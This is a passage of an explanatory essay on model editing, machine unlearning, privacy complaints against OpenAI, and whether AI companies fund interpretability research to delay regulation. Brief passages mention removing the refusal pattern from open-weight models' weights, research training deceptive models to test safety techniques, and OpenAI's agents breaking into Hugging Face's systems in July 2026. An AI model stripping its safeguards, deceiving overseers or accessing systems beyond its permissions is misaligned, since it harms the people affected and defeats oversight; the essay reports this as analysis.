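C protects the second charity's value. Without C, the same method would have changed that value to (0, 4), and the model might have given that charity the wrong director. A real layer stores far more subjects than it has room to keep separate, so the formula can make the total disturbance small but can't eliminate it.

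Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, which the model could not already have learned. Across 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and did the same for 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Simply training one layer on the new fact instead lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent.

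"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a way to comply with the law. The paper says that ROME edits one fact at a time, and it warns against treating language models as an authority on facts in critical settings. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, DARPA and Israeli science funds funded the work, so ROME, the best-known editing method, is poor evidence that AI companies fund such research to keep regulators away.

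### Which other answers should change?

A correct edit changes more than the sentence somebody complained about. If Daniel has replaced Ruth, the model should answer a group of related questions differently.

| Question | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|
| Who runs the charity? | It changes from Ruth to Daniel |
| Which organisation does Daniel run? | It changes to the charity |
| Where did the charity's director go to university? | It changes to Daniel's university |
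| Is Ruth still the director? | It changes to no |
| Who ran the charity in the year before Ruth retired? | It stays the same |
| Who runs the other charity? | It stays the same |

ROME doesn't reliably change the second answer, because the model stores "the charity's director is Daniel" separately from "Daniel is the director of the charity", and each needs its own edit. ROME can also change more than intended. When Meng and colleagues used it to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the edited model also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. If a company corrected one false statement about a person this way, the model could therefore produce several new ones.

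*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for these consequences, which researchers call ripple effects. Prominent editing methods often failed to make the related changes, even though the test covered only a small fraction of the possible changes. Three years later, researchers were still proposing new methods to address the problem, such as the one in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

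*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) was more critical. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether the edited model produced the new answer, and hadn't included cases where that answer would be wrong. The new tests used negated sentences and had the model check facts. If the model says "Daniel" both when asked who runs the charity and when asked who does not run it, the edit has tied a name to a prompt without teaching the model anything about the charity. Even the leading methods often succeeded through such shortcuts, and the paper compares the field's approach to adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to force a particular output. If that is right, the high scores for ROME and its successors overstate how well these methods could correct a record.

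Researchers also still do much of this work on small, old models. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tested whether editing methods could change a model's moral judgements, used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, for its main experiments. The companies that receive correction requests run far larger models.

### Finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

ROME seems to show how interpretability could lead to control, since the researchers found where the model recalls facts and edited the model there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between locating and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already recalled correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to recalling it. They then edited the fact at different layers and recorded how well each edit worked.

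Edits didn't generally work better where the tracing effect was stronger, as they should have if tracing had found the right place to edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing suggested that the fact wasn't stored.

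Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. On average, the middle layers are good for both recall and editing, but this doesn't show where a particular fact is stored. Changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there either. In practice, researchers can edit a fact without first locating it. *CounterMoral* applied ROME at a default layer, without causal tracing.

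The result matters for the law because correction and deletion are different duties. An edit that makes the model give the right date of birth may be enough for a person who wants a correction, but it doesn't show that anyone has found or removed the old date. The edit may also leave a trace. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), someone with access to the edited weights can use ROME's rank-one pattern to help identify which layer the edit changed.

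### What counts as unlearning?

Retraining a model from scratch without a person's records is expensive, but it ensures that those records have no influence on the new model's parameters. Researchers therefore use it as the standard for judging faster unlearning methods.

The comparison has to allow for chance. Training partly depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data will differ. One common definition, borrowed from research on data privacy, therefore compares probabilities. For any set of possible models, T, it requires:

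P(the unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(the retrained model is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. The researcher chooses ε and δ, which are both small numbers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier after unlearning than after retraining, so an outsider could hardly tell which one the company had done.

Few methods for language models come with such a guarantee. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. Some removal methods take less computing than full retraining and are just as strict. For example, a company can divide its training data among several smaller models and combine their answers. When someone asks for their records to be deleted, the company retrains only the model that saw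 them. But it has to set this up before training. Other methods adjust a finished model and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained one. Researchers developed nearly all of these for systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "dog" or "cat", and they are hard to apply to chatbots.

Most so-called unlearning in chatbots is therefore suppression. A company trains the model to avoid certain outputs, edits it, or puts a filter between the model and the user. Bogen and colleagues class model editing as suppression too. They think these methods resemble ordinary training in good behaviour more than forgetting, because they come with no guarantee that the information has left the parameters. Researchers often judge success by prompting the model and checking that the information no longer appears, but others have often recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly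 lost.

Even full retraining doesn't guarantee that a model will never produce the deleted information. A model trained on millions of phone numbers may still generate one that the company removed. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with permissive licences, but it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included holiday photographs from Disney World. A model may also infer a person's health from her age and address because it was trained on data about similar people, all of whom may have consented.

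The company must also decide what to delete. A man who asks it to remove pictures of himself may also appear in family photographs or in the background of a stranger's picture. Bogen and colleagues think there is no purely technical way to decide whether to remove those too. He stays in the model if the company removes too little, but removing too much deletes data that other people may want to keep there.

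### Two complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint didn't name him, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible. It said it could only block the information on certain prompts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*.

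noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that factual accuracy in large language models "remains an area of active research". This was the closest the company came to promising Schrems a tool. OpenAI used this "not ready" argument to excuse itself from a law already in force, rather than to postpone a new one.

OpenAI had taken a similar position in Italy a year earlier. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and allowed it to return at the end of April, after OpenAI had added several safeguards. One safeguard let people ask the company to erase inaccurate information about them, although OpenAI said that correcting it was technically impossible at the time. The authority did not require correction before letting the service resume, though its inquiry continued.

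noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, was about a much more serious error. A Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer gave the right number and sex of his children and the right home town. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb accused OpenAI of breaching the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

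This time the complainant asked for a technical remedy. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to stop producing inaccurate results. Holmen's case shows how hard such an order would be to carry out. ChatGPT probably didn't copy the story from a document, so the training data may contain no false record to remove. Fine-tuning might stop this answer without preventing similar false claims about other people.

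By then, OpenAI had changed the product around the model so that ChatGPT searched the internet before answering, which stopped it from calling Holmen a murderer. noyb replied that the false information was still in the system. Neither Holmen nor a regulator could easily check this from outside, because a model's parameters may still contain information that it leaves out of its answer to one prompt.

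Neither complaint has yet produced a ruling on whether OpenAI must change the model itself. In October 2026, Meyerdierks and Jansen wrote in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling Holmen's case. They think a chatbot's false statement counts as personal data if it appears factual but not if it appears fictional. Readers would probably take the story about Holmen as fact, because it named him and gave the right number of children.

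### What Canada's regulators accepted

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI told them that "untraining" a model so that it no longer uses a person's information "is not currently feasible". It explained that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights and that the model doesn't store copies of its training data.

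The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes two substitutes that OpenAI offered. The company would add a person's details to a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers, and it would filter them out of the data for future models. But it would do this only after verifying that the information referred to that person and nobody else, which someone with a common name might never be able to prove.

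The regulators called the blocklist a pragmatic response to a real technical difficulty. They still found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to correct or delete their information, partly because of the gap in verification. When they asked how well the models withheld private details, OpenAI said its internal tests had found GPT-3.5 98 per cent effective and GPT-4 100 per cent effective, but gave no corroboration. Its definition of private information was also narrower than the law's, which includes opinions and rumours about a person.

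The regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI's measures resolved part of the complaint. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told them about a new tool that finds and masks identifying details in training data before a model learns from them. The federal commissioner accepted that this tool, with other measures, might significantly reduce the risk that future models would disclose personal information, and declared that part of the complaint conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators had the same evidence but left that part unresolved, because filtering personal information isn't the same as getting consent.

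Of the cases about personal data, the federal commissioner's decision is the best evidence that a company's technical measure can soften how a rule is enforced. The commissioner said the decision relied on OpenAI's account of the tool and on the expectation that the company would keep improving its safeguards. But the tool was already in use, and it cleans data before training, so it doesn't edit a trained model or make it unlearn anything. The commissioner still found that OpenAI had broken the law. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* lists what the company agreed to do within six months, such as explaining more clearly how people can challenge the accuracy of an answer.

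OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the time the regulators ruled, three years after the first complaint in April 2023. The delay came from a large investigation, in which OpenAI also disputed the regulators' jurisdiction, and had nothing to do with a promised tool.

### Orders to delete the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models, which takes no editing tool. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without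 their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term in 2023, after the FTC accused it of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it gained from the data. None of these three companies had to delete a general-purpose language model, which costs far more to replace. A regulator might hesitate to order the destruction of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Bogen and colleagues think deleting a whole model at one person's request would probably go too far.

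Still, saying that no tool can delete specific information from a model protects a company if the regulator can only choose between a precise deletion and none, but it makes a harsher order more likely if the regulator can have the whole model destroyed. A company that fears such an order has a good commercial reason to fund unlearning research, because a method that worked would let it keep the model. The company would be acting selfishly, but it would need a tool that works, whereas under the delay claim a promise of one would be enough.

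### Will a filter satisfy a court?

Copyright owners have asked courts for similar remedies, and companies have usually responded with filters. Several music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, partly because Claude reproduced song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against this, including a filter, and to apply them to new models. A federal judge in California approved the agreement in January 2025. The agreement dealt with Claude's output and allowed the publishers to return to court if the safeguards failed, but it left open whether the training had been lawful. In March the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued.

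In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim about the images produced by Stability AI's image generator after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The High Court then ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it didn't store them. A week later, a regional court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued that its models hold learned patterns, not copies. The court held that if simple prompts can produce the lyrics, the model contains them, and that this counts as copying.

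If other courts follow the Munich judgment, a filter will be a weaker defence, because the model itself would contain an unlawful copy even if no user ever saw it. If they follow the High Court, a working filter may be all a company needs. The cases involved different works and different laws, and in Britain Getty had dropped its claim about training, so the courts weren't deciding exactly the same question. But the outcome didn't depend on a promise to remove material from the model in any of these disputes.

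### How much should the law expect?

The companies in these cases mostly said that no suitable tool existed or relied on one they already had. None told a regulator or a court that it had unlearned somebody's data and so had nothing left to delete. OpenAI's argument that no suitable tool existed helped it resist part of its duty, but this is the opposite of the promise that the delay claim describes. A critic can fairly say that the argument and the promise serve the same interest. The argument is easier to test, because a regulator can ask why the company built a product that cannot comply.

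Bogen and colleagues argue that output filters and unlearning can each help with particular goals, but that neither makes a model comply with the law in general. They would prefer lawmakers to stop hoping for a tool that does. They reject the idea that a model can do "everything but X", because a model that can generalise from school chemistry will always have some dangerous uses. They also doubt that unlearning will improve much in the near future.

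The interim version of the international report on AI safety, published for the Seoul summit in May 2024, was more hopeful, saying that unlearning could help to remove dangerous capabilities such as assistance with biological weapons. Bogen and colleagues quote this and object that nobody can clearly define which knowledge to remove. A supporter of unlearning could reply that making a weapon harder to build is worthwhile even if some users get past the safeguard. The paper's position is compatible with this reply, since it accepts that suppression can make some harmful outputs less likely. The disagreement is about whether a law should treat suppression as compliance.

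They advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each area of law. If a company removes the data it can identify and suppresses related output, a regulator might not seek a huge fine when something similar still appears. One precedent is a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court, which let Google satisfy the right to be forgotten by hiding search results from users in Europe, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

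Such a standard would suit AI companies, and many of the 37 authors worked for Google, Google DeepMind or Microsoft at the time. Several have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Nvidia. But a group that wanted to use unlearning to keep regulators away would be unlikely to publish a long explanation of why unlearning can't do what regulators want. Two of the authors also had a professional interest in making their own techniques sound more useful than the paper does. David Bau, an academic at Northeastern University, co-wrote the ROME paper, and Nicolas Papernot, listed under Google DeepMind, had earlier co-written a well-known paper on unlearning methods.

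A stricter answer is that the law shouldn't be relaxed to suit a product. noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg said after Holmen's complaint that people have a right to have false data about them changed "to reflect the truth", and that a small disclaimer is not enough. On that view, a company that can't correct its model should stop it from discussing private individuals until it can. A regulator could require a filter for this today, although a filter that recognises names will also block true statements about other people who share them. The reasonable-effort standard is more practical for a wrong date of birth, but the case for making the company bear the consequences of lacking a correction tool is much stronger when its model falsely accuses someone of murder.

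## Do the companies that do most of this research oppose rules the most?

If companies paid for interpretability research mainly to delay rules, the companies that most wanted a delay should fund it most, or at least promote it most. One way to test this is to compare what each company publishes with what it does in politics.

Seven firms are most relevant to this question. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI develop large models. Nvidia designs the chips that most of them use, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies.

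### Who publishes the research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19 of them (24 per cent), second only to research on training models with human feedback (39 per cent). Two papers (3 per cent) were on unlearning, but the count excludes unlearning for privacy because it has less to do with large-scale risks. The total for interpretability is given as 17 in the text and 19 elsewhere, but Anthropic's 12 papers are roughly two-thirds of either figure.

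A newer count covers many more papers but gives less detail about individual companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, used a language model to sort nearly 56,000 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model classed 2,328 as safety research, and the largest category was interpretability, with 657 papers. Google DeepMind researchers were authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

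That puts Anthropic last of the three, but the figures cover every kind of safety research and leave out work that didn't go through a conference. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website. Counts from company websites are also hard to compare, because each company publishes different kinds of work there. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* had to compare 233 papers from DeepMind with 59 blog posts from OpenAI. So Anthropic's lead in interpretability is clear for 2022 to 2024 and likely since then.

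The newer count also suggests that company motives can explain only part of the field. About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, AI company or funder on the researchers' list, and even if the search missed some links, most of the work came from elsewhere. But companies have more influence than their number of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability research by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had far more citations than research by leading American universities. Sharkey and colleagues, some of whom work for these companies, warn that interpretability could serve corporate interests at the expense of safety.

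The other firms contribute less. Meta released Captum, a free toolkit for explaining models' predictions, in 2019, but the company isn't known for work on the scale of Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### Where the political money goes

Lobbying totals are easy to find but don't show who opposes rules. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million in the same quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight,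 2026) puts the three companies' total higher, at about $7.5 million, up 61 per cent from a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for lobbying.

Anthropic spent over a third more than OpenAI, although it has supported more regulation. Its lobbying has grown quickly. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby.

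Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the filings list subjects but not which side a company took. Anthropic's subjects included children's safety online, export controls and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the industry's lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support. She may be right about the industry as a whole, but spending totals can't show whether this is true of a particular company.

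Election spending is more revealing because the groups say what kind of candidate they want. The largest is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) names Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among its backers. The super PAC planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026 on candidates who favour a single national approach to AI. A rival group, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight, and Anthropic pledged it $20 million. Meta set aside $65 million for two groups of its own that work on state elections.

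The opponents of state AI rules have much more to spend than the supporters, but Anthropic's pledge shows that they don't have all the money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure opposition to rules. The $115.5 million that Andreessen Horowitz had donated doesn't measure it either, because $47.5 million of it went to a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. That leaves at most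 $68 million for AI and everything else.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. The super PAC opposed the bill on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress and help China (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025). Its advertisements often don't mention AI. According to Common Dreams' *What Oligarchy Looks Like* (2026), one attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies technology to immigration enforcement, even though a Palantir co-founder helps to fund the super PAC.

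This strategy does not depend on promising that engineers will soon understand their models. It comes from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections and had no such promise to make. A company that wants to stop a law can pay to defeat the law's sponsor, which is faster and more reliable than funding a laboratory for years and hoping that legislators hear about its work.

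### How the seven firms compare

The firms' positions on particular laws are more informative than their spending. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law, before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European safety arrangements. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said after the signing that the law risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest companies.

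New York's RAISE Act would have required safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and banned the release of models that posed too great a risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version as too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging the Senate to pass a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

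The lobbying figures in the table cover the third quarter of 2026, except Google's, which comes from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and covers the first half of the year.

| Firm | Interpretability work | Political spending | Positions on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About two-thirds of the papers in the 2024 count | $2.11 million on lobbying; $20 million pledged to Public First | Endorsed SB 53; criticised, then welcomed, the RAISE Act; opposed the moratorium |
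| Google DeepMind | Large team, which published negative results in 2025 | About $6.5 million on lobbying (all of Google) | Google lobbied for the moratorium |
| OpenAI | Smaller but steady output | $1.53 million on lobbying; Brockman funds Leading the Future | Sought relief from state laws; welcomed the RAISE Act once amended |
| Meta | Captum toolkit | $5.9 million on lobbying; $65 million for state elections | Lobbied for the moratorium; called SB 53 a positive step once signed |
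| xAI | Little sign of any | Hard to separate from Musk's own donations | Musk backed SB 1047; xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data |
| Nvidia | Not a main part of its business | $2.15 million on lobbying; no PAC of its own | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes state-by-state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None; it invests | $115.5 million in donations, partly for cryptocurrency | Backed the moratorium; funds the campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor |

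In the table, the company that publishes the most interpretability research has supported the most rules, and the clearest opponent of state laws does no such research. This counts against the charge that companies fund the research in order to delay rules, though somebody may still use it for that purpose. The prediction of opposition to rules holds up better for companies that promote the research than for those that fund it, because Andreessen Horowitz, which told two governments that the black box problem was solved, is also one of the strongest opponents of regulation.

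The firms in the middle don't clearly fit either pattern. Google has a large interpretability team and lobbied for the moratorium, so a critic could limit the claim to Google. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' conduct or their stance on legislation. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but outside experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic the highest mark of the nine companies they assessed, a C+.

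### How much can seven firms show?

A single company leading in both this research and support for rules would be weak evidence that the two are connected. Even if they were unrelated, there would be a one in five chance that the same company among the five developers came first in both. The firms also aren't independent of one another. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, and Nvidia invests in its own customers, an arrangement that the researcher David Widder calls "circular spaghetti" in a Marketplace piece of the same name.

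A single cause might also explain why Anthropic both funds interpretability research and supports some regulation. Its founders left OpenAI partly over how seriously to take the dangers of AI, and people with that worry would probably do both. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic does both because it sells to banks and other cautious customers, who like suppliers with a reputation for safety. In either case, the research need not have made the company more supportive of regulation.

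Companies also change their positions. OpenAI would have counted as a supporter of regulation in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. In March 2025 the company proposed relief from state laws for firms that worked with the federal government.

A company's public position may differ from what its leaders pay for. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act while its co-founder Brockman was helping to fund a campaign against Bores, the act's sponsor. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI isn't responsible for all his opinions. But a New York legislator considering her next bill will probably be influenced more by what happened to Bores than by OpenAI's statement.

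A company that prefers a weak law to a strong one can still truthfully say it supports regulation. Leading the Future's spokesman says the group wants "a smart national regulatory framework for AI", and Anthropic also wants a national standard. A federal law could replace the state laws with something stronger, or it could abolish them and put almost nothing in their place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could be read as a preference for weak regulation, because the law is much lighter than SB 1047, which the company was lukewarm about.

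A better test would follow each company's interpretability budget over time, but none of the companies publishes that figure. If Google's budget rose whenever a bill advanced and fell when the bill died, that would be far stronger evidence than any comparison between companies.

### Why else would a company pay for it?

If delaying regulation isn't the main reason companies fund this research, something else must be. Delaney and his colleagues examined what companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research, so their report is an obvious place to look for a delay motive. They considered reputation, regulation and usefulness, and set aside the personal values of the people in charge.

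They expected the effect on reputation to be weak among customers, few of whom follow interpretability. But engineers do follow it, so impressive results help a company hire. A company that understands its models better may also find ways to improve them, though nobody can say in advance which improvements will follow. They also suggested that the amount of interpretability research may have less to do with incentives than with Anthropic's values and history, since Anthropic wrote most of the papers.

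Their analysis of regulation is almost the opposite of the delay claim. A rule becomes more practical once somebody can check whether people obey it, as with the roadside alcohol test. Their example is a rule that self-driving cars must ignore pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash. Companies may therefore worry that interpretability will hasten burdensome rules, and an executive who wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to spend less on interpretability.

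But if rules requiring explanations are coming anyway, a company that leads in interpretability will find them easier to obey than its rivals will. That gives it a selfish reason to fund the research and perhaps to welcome the rules, which is closer to regulatory capture than to delay.

Companies have a simpler reason to study unlearning. It doesn't make a model more useful, but it could help them comply with deletion requests, avoid an embarrassing leak of personal data, or persuade a regulator that a model can't help anyone build a weapon.

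Delaney and colleagues' analysis most supports a cynical view of companies' motives when it discusses safety evaluations. They say companies may prefer to develop the tests themselves so that they can shape them, for example by designing tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. A company could do the same with interpretability if a law accepted a scan of a model's internals as proof of safety.

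They also describe research that seems to go against a company's interests. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a small model to deceive people, to test whether safety techniques can remove the behavior. When the techniques fail, the company has given legislators evidence of a danger, and perhaps a future plaintiff evidence that it knew. Anthropic pioneered this work. Its motives are probably mixed, but avoiding regulation is unlikely to be one of them.

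### The opposite accusation

In October 2025 Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI systems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of speeding up regulation. He said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

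Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

The exemption is a good answer to concerns about small start-ups, but a less convincing one for companies a little above the threshold, because a fixed cost weighs most on the smallest firms that have to obey the rule. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $600 million would spend about 0.8 per cent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. The real cost of SB 53 is probably much lower, because it mostly requires developers to publish the kind of safety plans that the largest ones were already publishing. The law therefore costs Anthropic little, which supports Sacks's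 suspicion a little, but it also does little to hold back competitors.

If Anthropic wanted to use interpretability to shape regulation in its own favor, it would do much better to ask for a law requiring every developer to scan its models' internals before release. Anthropic already has the researchers to do this, while most of its rivals would have to hire such researchers or buy the service. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed such a law in 2025, when it would have hurt xAI and Meta much more than Anthropic.

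By 2026 the accusation had shifted from start-ups to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of them come from China. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that these models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning American policymakers about the dangers of Chinese models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as cheaper rivals were catching up.

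Loke still thinks the companies' fears are partly real. So does Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, although he warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". The word "cartel" could apply literally, because OpenAI has asked for antitrust protection, and competitors that agree to slow down together may need an exemption from competition law. OpenAI also has an innocent reason to ask, because developers have good cause to tell one another quickly about failures like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

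Interpretability research helped reveal a particular risk of open-weight models. In 2024 researchers found that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. Anyone with the weights can edit them to remove that pattern, and people now share many models altered in this way. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the possible harm outweighs the benefit to security researchers. A company that wants restrictions on open models can therefore cite this kind of editing as a reason for a rule. Such a rule would also protect the company's business, but that doesn't make the argument for it wrong.

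### When both accusations can be true

If Sacks was right that Anthropic brought about the state disclosure laws, then Anthropic wasn't using its research to delay them.

Both accusations can be true if they concern different rules. Halden's home state, for instance, is considering outside testing of models before release. Halden's lobbyist suggests a lighter bill that would require each developer to publish an annual account of what it finds inside its models. Halden already has a laboratory, so this would cost it almost nothing, but a smaller competitor would have to build one. The legislature passes the lighter bill and drops outside testing. Halden has used its research to put off a strict rule and obtain a light one that its competitor can hardly afford, while truthfully telling reporters that it supports regulation.

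Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, suspects Amodei of something like this. In *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, published in The Tribune, she discusses his September 2026 call to slow the development of the most advanced models and argues that his proposals could be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. She objects to letting a company-run body set the safety standards, and makes a similar complaint about a public-private partnership proposed by Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind. She isn't against slowing down, but would trust a slowdown more if the government ordered it.

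Within a year, one critic accused Anthropic of causing too much regulation and another suggested it was trying to prevent regulation. Both could be right if the company wants light disclosure laws and industry-run standards instead of a strong regulator. But if a critic treats support for a rule as regulatory capture and opposition to it as delay, no position the company takes can count in its favor. To avoid this, critics have to name the rule, say what stronger rule it displaced, and show who would have paid for each.

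### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Infobae reports that they agreed to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

Companies that had supported state laws signed the accord, and so did companies that had lobbied to block them, so a signature is no evidence of a company's attitude to regulation. Meta gave up little by signing because no court can enforce the accord, and Anthropic would have looked odd if it had refused.

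The accord could still reduce the pressure for a law. In the environmental experiments, voluntary programmes weakened people's demand for regulation most when the whole industry joined, and all the main American developers joined this accord. It is a much more plausible substitute for a law than any laboratory research, because an official can point to six signatures and a promise of audits without explaining how a model works.

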